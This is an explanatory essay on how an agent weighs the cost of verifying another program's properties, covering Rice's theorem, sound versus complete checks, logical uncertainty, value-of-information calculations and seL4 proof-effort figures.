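# The cost of verifying another system's properties, and how an agent chooses what to check

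## What it means to check a property of another system, and why it costs something

In computer science, verification means establishing whether a system has a stated property, such as halting on every input or never writing outside its own memory. Decision theory treats verification as a choice. An agent that is about to rely on another system can spend time, money or computing power to learn whether the system has the property the agent needs, or it can skip the check and accept the risk. The right choice depends on what the agent stands to lose and on the resources the check requires, which depend heavily on the kind of property.

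Suppose an agent can delegate a task to another program. Delegating is worth +10 if the program has the property the agent needs and −90 if it doesn't. Not delegating is worth 0. If the agent starts out 95% confident that the program has the property, delegating is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5 on average, so an agent that can't check should delegate. The margin is thin, because at 90% confidence the average falls to 0. How much the agent should give up to be surer is a separate calculation that requires some idea of what a check can reveal.

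### Properties and checks

A property is a statement about a system that is either true or false of it. In the example it might be "it will cooperate" or "it never writes outside its own memory". Here is a small program that owns ten memory cells, numbered 0 to 9, and takes a whole number i and a value v as input:

```
store(i, v):
    if i < 10:
        cell[i] = v
```

Some properties of a program depend only on its text, such as whether it is identical to a program the checker already trusts. A character-by-character comparison settles this with very little computation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program called CliqueBot that uses only this check. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. CliqueBot cooperates exactly when the opponent's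 source code matches its own byte for byte. No defector can exploit it, but it also defects against a program that behaves identically and has one extra space in the file.

The agent usually cares about behaviour. Behaviour on given inputs is often easy to establish by running the program. For example, `store` writes to cell 3 when i = 3 and writes nothing when i = 12. Behaviour on all inputs is harder to establish. When i = −1, the test `i < 10` succeeds and the program writes to a cell that belongs to somebody else, which no number of runs with positive i would have revealed.

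A specification is a property written precisely enough to prove or test. "Never writes outside its own memory" becomes a specification when somebody states which cells the program owns and adds "for every i and every v". A check is any procedure that uses resources to produce evidence about a property, such as a proof, bounded search, simulation or test. A sound check never passes a system that lacks the property, and a complete check passes every system that has it.

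It is easy to make a check sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM that a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. More useful checks fall between these extremes. The rule "Pass any program that contains no write instruction" is sound, but it rejects a repaired `store` that tests `0 <= i < 10`. The rule "Pass any program that makes no stray write for i from 0 to 20" is complete, but it passes the broken version of `store`.

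Under the delegation payoffs, a wrong pass leads to the −90, while a wrong rejection only forfeits the 10, so the agent has reason to prefer soundness. Meyer prefers it too, for engineering reasons, but adds that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. He also observes that whether a mistake makes a tool unsound or incomplete depends on the tool's purpose. A tool that mistakes live code for dead code is merely incomplete if it gives style warnings, but unsound if it is part of a compiler that deletes dead code.

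### Why visible code does not make certainty free

An agent that has another system's entire source code may still have to do work to be certain of the system's properties. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof leans on the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input, which no procedure answers correctly in every case. Suppose some procedure D could always tell whether a program writes outside its memory. Take any program a and any input x, and write a new program t that simulates a on x inside its own memory and then, if the simulation stops, writes to a forbidden cell. Program t breaks the rule exactly when a halts on x. D's verdict on t would therefore solve the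 halting problem, so D cannot exist. (Rice's theorem in its original form covers the outputs that programs compute. A stray write is an action, but the same construction works.)

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this construction to study a gatekeeper who must admit or refuse programs based on their code. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and easy to read. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, though a search has found no counterexamples below 4 × 10^18. The program passed every test, up to a million steps. The tests were still of some use, because at step 1,001 they caught a similar program built on the false claim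 that every square is below one million.

If a program does something it must never do, watching it long enough will reveal the violation, but no system of machine-checkable evidence can prove compliance for every program that complies. Pérez-Acle proves that such evidence can neither confirm every compliant program nor expose every violating one when the requirement is that published output must not depend on a secret, or that every request must eventually get an answer. A requirement that the program call the audit routine before any write is easier to verify, because a finite record of the program doing so proves compliance, whatever the program does later. An agent that is free to choose its requirement can sometimes choose one of this form.

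A particular program can still be checked. Rice's theorem limits only procedures that must be right about every program, and Meyer notes that analysers settle termination for very large classes of real ones. A gatekeeper can also refuse whatever it cannot prove safe, as the verifier for eBPF, a system for extending an operating-system kernel, does. The hard cases also don't seem to turn up by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of them unsafe. Watching for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, and watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Random instructions are a poor substitute for software that somebody wrote, especially if it was written to get past a check. The experiment supports the modest claim that the hard cases are mostly adversarial.

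Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle run a program until its state repeats and then stop, but even a small program can have too many states to visit. A program with just three 32-bit integer variables has 2^96 states, or more than 10^28 (Tripakis, 2019, *State explosion*). A checker that visited a billion states a second would need about 2.5 trillion years.

A clever checker can shorten this work for many programs, but not for all. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that always correctly decides whether a program misbehaves within its first T steps must take roughly T steps on some short program. That program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict reached much sooner would be wrong. For a machine with m bits of memory, T is 2^m.

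The solution is to reason about many states at once. In the repaired `store`, the write happens only if i lies between 0 and 9, and this single observation covers every possible i. Automated tools do something similar through abstraction, which discards detail to shrink the set of states. The drawback, as Donaldson (2026) describes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a personal account of two decades in verification and testing, is that such tools may report false alarms, though they stay sound.

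### Being unsure about what the code already settles

An agent reading `store` has all the information it needs to tell whether the program is safe, but before it thinks of negative numbers, it is still unsure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. If the output depends on an unseen coin toss, the observer has to look at the coin, but if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the observer can find the answer by thinking.

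Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, its rules require B to be at least as probable as A. Every true statement of arithmetic follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In the delegation example, if the code the agent has read settles the property, then the agent's 95% is an error under these rules, which allow only 0% or 100%. No agent with limited time can meet that standard, so a reasonable 95% needs some other justification.

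The record of similar cases can justify a probability. If nineteen out of twenty comparable programs had the property, 95% is a sensible place to start. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the things a good reasoner should do, and their theory of logical induction offers a more general standard. It treats every statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, with the reasoner's probability as the price. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profit at these prices while risking only a limited amount of money. This covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

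Suppose a reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "this program's nth output is below 10" at 50 cents, even as one after another was proved true. A trader who bought every time could take unlimited money from it. Prices that satisfy the requirement must therefore come to reflect the pattern, often long before the proofs arrive. When no fast method can find a pattern, as seems true of distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Levine applies the idea to the statement that another program will cooperate, so an agent can hold and revise a graded belief while it searches for a proof.

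Garrabrant and colleagues supply an algorithm that meets the requirement but call it impractical. It wastes resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run or come with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. Those guarantees therefore don't justify relying on a 95% probability that it assigns today to a claim about one program. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to work on, which an agent with limited resources for checking has to do.

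### The kinds of cost

Verifying a program requires a specification. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that writing the specification often takes more effort than verifying the program. One of their examples is a function that sorts the elements at every third position of a list. Its specification has three clauses: the output contains the same elements as the input, the other positions do not change, and the elements at every third position are in non-decreasing order. Without the first clause, a program that writes zero at every third position would pass. Specialists needed several person-weeks to write and review 164 specifications of about this size.

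Language models can draft specifications, but it is hard to tell how good the drafts are. The best of six models in the experiment, all from 2025 or earlier, produced specifications that passed the tests for 28% of the problems. Much of that low score could be due to weak proving, because the tests relied on a model to prove that a specification accepts each correct example, and the best prover managed this for only 50 of the 164 human-written specifications.

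*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) also reports a result that should worry a delegating agent more. When the models received faulty code along with the requirements, the code sometimes misled them as they wrote the specifications. An agent that lets the program it is checking influence the specification may therefore certify the fault.

Then somebody has to find the proof, and it is hard to predict how long that will take. Donaldson writes that a person working with a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a formal argument, never knows how close they are to finishing. A minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery, which then has to be added to every theorem that depends on the lemma. AI agents now do much of this work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to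 verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, in 102 days, but the two researchers still had to lay out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their main theorem restricts what may appear on the console. A system that printed nothing would satisfy it, so they also ran the kernel to check that it produces output.

Running a check takes work of its own. With a proof, this is usually less work than finding the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, did not have to inspect their proofs because a proof checker did it for them. An exhaustive search requires no proof, and nearly all the work is in running it.

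The agent may also have to repeat the check, because a proof covers only one version of a program. Donaldson reports that when the developers of seL4, a formally verified kernel, added a single feature, re-verification took around a person-year. With some automated verifiers, a proof that succeeded before can fail after someone renames a variable.

Delay is a cost even when the labour is free. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that as the code for their verified authorization engine grew, its proofs became more brittle and eventually delayed deployments. In the delegation example, the +10 may be available only today, in which case a proof that arrives tomorrow is worth nothing to the agent.

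## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

A check is worth paying for only if at least one of its possible results would change what the agent does. An agent that will delegate whether a test passes or fails gains nothing from running it, however interesting the result. Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning something before acting the value of information:

value of information = expected payoff of acting after seeing the result − expected payoff of acting now

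In both terms, the agent takes the action that looks best given what it knows at that point, and the cost of the information is subtracted afterwards. Ronald Howard set out the mathematics in 1966, and the statistician I. J. Good proved a year later that free information never lowers the payoff an agent expects. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, thinks it fairly clear that Leonard Savage already knew Good's result in 1954.

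Thinking also produces information and uses resources. In 1952 Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores the time and effort of reasoning, from Type II rationality, which takes them into account. By 1968 he was proposing to control a chess program's search on this principle. Working programs followed in the late 1980s, notably from Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, and from Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Their central quantity is the value of computation, the expected improvement in a decision from running a computation minus the utility lost by spending time and other resources on it. Searching for a proof and simulating a program are both computations, so an agent can value them in the same way.

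### A perfect check

In the delegation example, let G be the gain from delegating to a program that has the property (10), L the loss from delegating to one that lacks it (90), and p the agent's confidence that this program has it. Without a check, delegating pays pG − (1 − p)L on average and refusing pays 0, so the agent delegates if p is above L/(G + L), which is 0.9. With a perfect check, the agent delegates only if the program has the property, and averages pG. Subtracting the better of the two unchecked payoffs leaves

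value of a perfect check = min(pG, (1 − p)L)

Without the check, an agent that is more than 90% confident would delegate, so the check is worth the expected loss it avoids, (1 − p)L. A less confident agent would refuse, so the check is worth the expected gain it makes possible, pG.

At 95% confidence, a perfect check raises the average payoff from 5 to 9.5, so it is worth 4.5. At 99% it is worth 0.9, and at 100% it is worth nothing. Its value peaks at 9 when the agent is 90% confident and has no preference between delegating and refusing. At 50%, when the agent is least sure what the check will find, it is worth only 5.

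The value of a check depends as much on the payoffs as on the agent's doubt. Suppose the property is tidy log messages, and untidy ones would only reduce the value of delegating from 10 to 9. The agent will delegate either way, so a check is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is. An agent should therefore check properties that it doubts and that could change its decision.

Checking often delays a decision. Horvitz and colleagues describe a program that must recommend whether to put a 75-year-old woman in intensive care on a ventilator after she suddenly has trouble breathing. Ventilating her needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia, but if her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 medical variables, and until it finishes, it has only an upper and a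 lower bound on that probability. On a computer of the time, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds.

The doctors only need to know whether the final number lies above or below the point at which treatment becomes the better choice. In preliminary experiments, the program obtained a large fraction of the value of the finished calculation well before the end. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to delegate should stop calculating and delegate once it has established that its final confidence will be between 92% and 99%, because it would delegate at any confidence in that range.

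Delay also lowers the value of a perfect check. If the +10 shrinks by 1 for every hour of waiting, a perfect check that takes d hours is worth 4.5 − 0.95d to an agent that starts at 95%. A five-hour check is then worse than no check, even if it is free.

### Checks that make mistakes

A sound check may still fail to pass some share α of the programs that have the property. For an agent that would otherwise delegate, such a check is worth

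max(0, (1 − p)L − αpG)

The first term is the loss avoided by refusing bad programs, and the second is the gain forgone by refusing good ones. At 95% confidence, the value is 4.5 − 9.5α, so a sound check that fails a fifth of good programs is worth 2.6. Above an α of about 0.47, the check is worth nothing because the agent would delegate even after a failed check. If α is 0.5, a failed check lowers the agent's confidence from 95% to 90.5%, which is still above the break-even point.

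This limit matters for automated proof. If a prover failed on good programs as often as the best one did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, α would be about 0.7, and an agent that was 95% confident should not use it. An agent that was 70% confident should, because it would refuse without the check. For that agent, a sound check is worth (1 − α)pG, or 2.1, and it has some value as long as it passes some good programs.

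A complete check, which may pass some share β of the bad programs, reverses the positions. If β is 0.4, the check is worth 2.7 to the agent that is 95% confident, because a failure proves the program is bad and saves the agent from delegating to it. The same check is worth nothing to the agent that is 70% confident, because a failure only confirms its refusal and a pass raises its confidence to 85%, which is not enough to delegate.

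The preference for soundness in the delegation example therefore applies to an agent inclined to refuse, which needs a sound or nearly sound check so that it can believe a pass. If the agent is already inclined to delegate, it needs failures it can believe, which a complete check provides.

### Why judging one test at a time misleads

The agent at 70% confidence can still use the complete check if it runs it more than once. Suppose the runs are independent, so a bad program passes each one with probability 0.4 regardless of the other results. After two passes, the agent's confidence is 93.6% and it delegates. It delegates to a good program with probability 0.7 and to a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048. Two runs are therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.048 × 90 = 2.68, while a single run is worth 0.

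The table extends the calculation to longer plans. The agent stops at the first failure, so it usually runs fewer tests than it planned. The last column assumes a price of 1 per test.

| Passes required before delegating | Confidence after the last pass | Value before the price | Average number of tests run | Value after the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 2.68 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
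| 3 | 97.3% | 5.27 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 6.31 | 3.29 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 6.72 | 3.99 | 2.73 |

The best plan requires four passes and is worth 3.02. An agent that values each test as if it were the last would never run the first one. If somebody ran that test for it and the program passed, the agent would value the next test at 3.27 and choose to run it.

Economists and computer scientists call this way of valuing a test myopic. Russell and Wefald call the premise behind it the single-step assumption and show that it is "untenable in general". They still used it in a program for the board game Othello, which soundly beat a conventional search while examining significantly fewer positions. The assumption does no harm when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. In the table, the improvements are 0, 2.68, 2.59, 1.04 and 0.41, so the assumption causes trouble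 only at the first step.

The figures also depend on the tests being independent. If every bad program that passes the first test would also pass all the others, perhaps because none of the tests covers negative inputs, then a hundred passes leave the agent at 85.4% and the whole series is worth nothing.

### How long to go on

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study the general problem in *Selecting Computations*. An agent must choose among several actions whose payoffs it doesn't know. Before choosing, it can run computations, each of which changes its estimates of the payoffs and subtracts a fixed amount c from what it finally receives. It can stop at any point and take the action that looks best.

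On average, the best plan runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. The agent could always stop immediately, so the best plan's expected benefit must at least equal its expected cost, and that benefit cannot exceed the value of perfect information. For the agent at 70% confidence, perfect information is worth 7, so if each test costs 1, the best plan runs at most seven tests on average, whichever tests are available. The four-pass plan runs an average of 3.29.

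A particular run of simulations can last much longer than average. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action succeeds half the time, and an unfamiliar one succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the unfamiliar action, and its choice of what to do next depends only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. If the cost per simulation is low enough, the agent should continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the difference can stay in that range for any length of time. An agent that follows the optimal policy can therefore spend more on simulations than the decision was worth. It is still right to continue, because past costs can't be recovered and the agent faces the same choice as at the start each time the difference returns to 0. Hay and colleagues write in their introduction that an optimal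 policy may compute forever, which slightly overstates their result, since they also prove that it stops with probability 1.

They also work out when an agent can trust myopic valuation. If it favours running another computation, the best plan is also to continue. If it favours stopping, the best plan may still be to continue, as it is at 70% confidence in the table. But if myopic valuation would favour stopping now and in every situation the agent could reach from here, the best plan is to stop.

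This result gives a firm limit on the number of simulations for one common kind of decision. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the agent must choose between an option worth a known amount λ and an action that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely, the best plan never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation on the same scale. The delegation example takes this form if the agent wants to know how often a program succeeds, rather than whether it has a fixed property. Rescaling −90 to 0 and +10 to 1 makes refusing worth 0.9. The agent should then run at most 87 simulations if each costs 0.1 on the original scale, and at most 6 if each costs 1.

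Which action an agent should investigate first can depend on its other options. Hay and colleagues show that, for choices of this kind, there is in general no way to score each action, using only what the agent knows about that action, so that the highest-scoring one is always the right one to investigate. In their example, action A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, action B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, all with equal probability, and learning the true value of either costs 0.2. If the agent has no other good option, it should investigate A first. It would choose B by default, and even B's lower value beats A's average of 0, so learning about B alone would not change its choice. If the agent also has a safe option worth 1, it should investigate B first, because it would switch to the safe option if B turned out to be worth 0.25.

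Another approach treats the choice of simulations as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns which machine pays best by playing them. Hay and colleagues object that a player pays for every bad pull, while simulating a disaster takes no more computation than simulating a success. Bandit algorithms therefore avoid options that look poor, even when the agent most needs to know whether they are. They also have no rule for when to stop simulating.

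Hay and colleagues propose the blinkered policy, a compromise between myopic valuation and the full calculation. It considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. In trials with 25 actions, it outperformed every other policy tested. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A related method estimates the value of information without assuming prior probabilities. With 10,000 simulated games available per move, it won 64% of its 9×9 Go games against a bandit-based program.

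### Estimating the value of a computation

Finding the best plan exactly is impractical for most problems. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) starts from two quantities that are easier to calculate. The improvement from running a computation and then continuing optimally is at least the myopic value of information, since the agent could stop after one step, and at most the value of perfect information. In the delegation example at 70% confidence, these limits are 0 and 7, and the four-pass plan improves the decision by 6.31.

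Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of three quantities, minus a multiple of the computation's cost. Two are the limits just described, and the third is the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation bears on. For example, if an agent is about to simulate one city, the third quantity is what it would gain from knowing that city's fate for certain. A program finds good weights by testing them on thousands of simulated decisions.

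Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on a yes-or-no prediction, where the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the best possible performance at every cost level and was 20% better on average than myopic valuation. They also fitted a weighted combination of the limits to exactly calculated values. When each piece of evidence cost 0.001, the value of a computation depended mostly on the value of perfect information. When each piece cost 0.1, it equaled the myopic value, because an agent that has reason to run only one computation loses nothing by ignoring later ones. An agent considering one demanding proof can therefore use the myopic formula, but it needs to look further ahead if it could run thousands of easy tests.

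When choosing among two to five actions, the learned rule scored 0.6535 on average, or 99.1% of the best possible score of 0.6596. Myopic valuation scored 0.60, and always using every available computation scored 0.20. The blinkered policy scored slightly higher than the learned rule, at 0.6559, but it takes more computing power as problems grow. On small planning problems, the learned rule reached 98.4% of the optimum. No comparison with the optimum is available for larger ones, because calculating it would have taken more than six hours.

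These are toy problems, and Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an exact model of how each computation will affect the agent's beliefs. Few agents have such a model of a proof search. Donaldson described a person working with a proof assistant who never knows how close the end is, and that person could not supply the numbers the model needs.

### Paying to decide whether to pay

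Estimating the value of a check itself takes computation. The agent apparently has to decide whether that computation is worthwhile, then whether making that decision is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, consider an agent that can pause at any step to improve its plan while the world carries on around it. They prove that deciding optimally when to pause is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, but their proof works by running the planner to completion and recording every state it passes through. An agent that used this method to learn exactly how much another hour of proof search would contribute would first have to carry out the search. Lin and colleagues do not claim that this is the only method, but they call optimal allocation of thinking time "utterly impractical".

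Their own solution is to assume that the current step of thinking will be the last, and to repeat the calculation at every step. They report good results on several simulated problems. But this is the same myopic assumption, and repeating the calculation doesn't always correct for it. The agent that starts at 70% confidence will get 0 every time, because it never runs the test that would change its beliefs.

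Another solution is to do the time-consuming deliberation in advance. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that a system use its idle time to measure how quickly its own methods converge, so the figures are ready in an emergency. Callaway and colleagues test a version of this idea in a hypothetical tornado warning. An official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. A supercomputer can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time, and a simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

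Choosing the next city with the learned rule took a few thousandths of a second. To be cautious, Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, which left the official time for at most one fewer simulation. The learned rule still led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly, for both numbers of cities and every simulation length. They did not count the time spent learning the rule, reasoning that officials could reuse it in many emergencies. An agent that faces a decision only once could not spread that time over many uses.

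The regress is therefore a good objection to the claim that an agent can allocate its thinking perfectly, but a weak one to making a rough estimate before a costly check, because calculating min(pG, (1 − p)L) takes a moment and a proof may take weeks. The estimate alone can also rule out a check. At 95% confidence, no check that costs more than 4.5 is worth running, however good it is. If the check also takes only a moment, the agent would do better to run it by habit without estimating.

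### Where the probabilities come from

All of these calculations start from p, and standard probability theory requires p to be 0 or 1 once the agent has read code that settles the property. At either value, even a perfect check is worth nothing. Taken literally, the theory implies that an agent should never spend resources on a proof about a program whose code it has read.

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a rational agent has to be consistent only across the possibilities it has not yet ruled out, which can include some that are logically impossible. An agent that has read a program but not finished reasoning about it can still entertain two possibilities, that the program is safe and that it isn't. A proof eliminates one of them, just as looking at a flipped coin eliminates heads or tails.

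Pettigrew uses this idea to extend Good's theorem to logical learning. An agent should reason further when the cost of reasoning, r, is less than the expected improvement in its later decisions. The 4.5 in the delegation example therefore still applies, whether the agent is unsure about a coin or about the consequences of code it has read.

Pettigrew mainly wants to answer the worry that Hacking's account excuses lazy reasoners. Someone who doubts an obvious logical truth is irrational, because removing the doubt would take almost no effort. A first-year student who doubts one of de Morgan's laws may not be, because the derivation takes the student real effort, but a logic teacher who has worked through it a hundred times has no such excuse. A being that could reason instantly and without effort ought to know every logical truth, but it would not have to know every empirical fact, because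 gathering evidence would still take effort.

This justifies assigning a logical fact some probability between 0 and 1, but doesn't determine which. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* illustrates the general problem with an urn that contains white, red and blue balls. The probability of drawing white might be 1/3, because there are three colours, or 1/2, because the ball is either white or not. Similarly, we can divide a program's possible behaviour into two cases (it stays within its memory or it doesn't) or three (it stays within its memory, writes below it or writes above it). If we treat the cases as equally likely, a perfect check is worth 5 with two cases and 3.3 with three.

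Under Pettigrew's rule, an agent must pay for a check only if the check is worth the price under every set of probabilities compatible with the agent's opinions. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that a program is safe and 80% confident that it will pass a certain test, but has no opinion about how often unsafe programs fail. If unsafe programs always fail, the test is worth 3. If they fail less than 40% of the time, it is worth nothing, so the agent need not pay anything for it. If the agent learns that the test is sound, meaning that unsafe programs always fail it, only the first case remains and the agent should pay up to 3. Soundness therefore settles how much the test is worth, as well as preventing a serious error.

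The same approach helps an agent that cannot settle on a value for p. If it is sure only that p lies between 0.8 and 0.97, a perfect check is worth at least 2.7 throughout that range, so it should buy one that costs 2. It should refuse one that costs 10, because a perfect check is never worth more than 9 with these payoffs. If the check costs 5, the right choice depends on where p lies in the range, so this approach cannot determine it.

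Repeated observations can partly replace a prior. Hay and colleagues use the results of past simulations to derive upper limits on the value of further ones, assuming only that payoffs have known limits and that the results are independent draws. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and two actions have averaged 0.8 and 0.5 over 50 simulations each, a further simulation of either is worth at most about 0.00004. If it costs more than that, the agent can stop, whatever it believed beforehand. An agent can collect this kind of evidence by running a program on randomly chosen inputs, but not for a one-off question such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, where p remains a matter of judgement.

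## Estimating the cost of a full proof

An agent that is 95% confident in the delegation example should spend at most 4.5 on a perfect check, so it needs to estimate what a proof would cost. No method can do this for every statement, because proving something about even a short program can be very hard, as in the Goldbach example. In *Proof Engineering*, a set of slides, Klein, Matichuk and colleagues (2015) ask whether anyone can predict a proof's size, duration and cost. They answer "Of course not", but suggest that prediction may be possible for program verification, at least statistically and some of the time.

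They had unusually good data because they worked on the proof of seL4, the verified kernel whose repair effort was discussed earlier. Most of what is known about the effort a large proof takes comes from that project.

### What seL4 cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. In July 2009 its developers completed a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort.

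| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the detailed design matches the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the detailed design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Published totals for seL4 differ because they count different parts of the work. The figure of 11 person-years covers only the two proofs. Adding the tools brings the total to the often-quoted 20, adding the specifications brings it to 20.5, and adding the kernel itself brings it to 22.7. These figures are all approximate, because the team analysed effort week by week only for some later work and describes the rest as "rough, conservative estimates".

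An agent that can reuse existing tools should start its estimate from the 11 person-years, and perhaps from less. The team expected that repeating the proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including writing the kernel. It put the cost of the original project at $362 per line of code and the cost of a repeat at $127, though the second figure is a forecast by people who had already done the work once. Both figures work out to about $139,000 per person-year. The industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme that does not require a proof about the code even at its highest level.

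Line counts vary too. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the 2009 proof covered 7,500, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. The same page lists the proof as 200,000 lines, all written by hand. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about misleading statistics in this field, cites the original paper to show that the 200,000 lines include automatically generated proofs and that people wrote 165,000 of them. The total had grown to 480,000 lines of specification and proof by 2014, according to *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), as the team added features and proved further properties.

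Those further properties took much less work to prove than the first one. Integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove it about the short abstract specification and then use the existing proof to show that it also held for the C code. The team estimated that proving it directly about the code would have taken roughly ten times as long. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, compared with an estimated 20 person-years or more without the earlier proof.

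An agent should therefore estimate the total effort of proving all the properties it needs. If it needed only integrity, a direct proof would take about 6 person-years, compared with 11 for full correctness. If it also needed confidentiality, direct proofs would take at least 26 person-years, compared with about 15 if it proved correctness first.

### Verification burden

Verification burden is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. Effort can be measured in any unit, such as person-years, dollars or language model tokens. The ratio is attractive for forecasting because the effort of writing a program is usually known before anyone considers proving it correct.

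The proof of seL4 is usually said to have taken five times as much effort as the programming, 20 person-years compared with 4. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) likewise puts formal verification at about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering. However, the 4 person-years are an estimate from SLOCCount, a program that calculates development cost from the number of lines of code, and not a figure from the project's records. The team itself puts the effort of writing the kernel at 2.2 person-years.

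| Proof effort | Programming effort | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (proofs and tools) | 4 (SLOCCount's estimate) | 5.0 |
| 20.5 (proofs, tools and specifications) | 2.2 (team's figure) | 9.3 |
| 11 (the two proofs) | 2.2 (team's figure) | 5.0 |
| 6 (forecast for a repeat) | 2.2 (team's figure) | 2.7 |

A ratio of 5 between proof effort and programming effort is reasonable for the seL4-specific proofs, but the usual calculation reaches it by dividing the larger proof total by an overstated programming effort. For a group that had to build its own tools, the ratio would have been above 9. The programming figure is also an unreliable baseline, because the seL4 team wrote its kernel unusually fast. Another group, which had experience with an earlier kernel, needed about 6 person-years to write one called Pistachio.

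The proof effort measured on one program can be a misleading guide to the effort for another, even if both measurements are exact. *Benchmarking Crimes* gives the example of a function that sorts a list. Its specification might require only that the output be in increasing order and have the right length. A stronger specification also requires every number in the output to come from the input, and a still stronger one requires each number to appear equally often in both lists. The proof gets harder each time, even though the code is the same.

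The post's objection to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code also applies to verification burden. A low burden may mean that the proof engineers were efficient or that they proved very little.

### Proof size grows faster than the statement

The size of the statement is a better guide. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 work and two of the largest software proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments. Within each of these six developments, the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement.

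The result depends on how the sizes of the proof and the statement were measured, which Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues explain in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. The size of a proof includes the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on, so a two-line proof counts as huge if it uses a theorem whose proof is huge. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. "The kernel never writes outside its memory" is short in English, but its size includes every definition needed to say what the kernel does.

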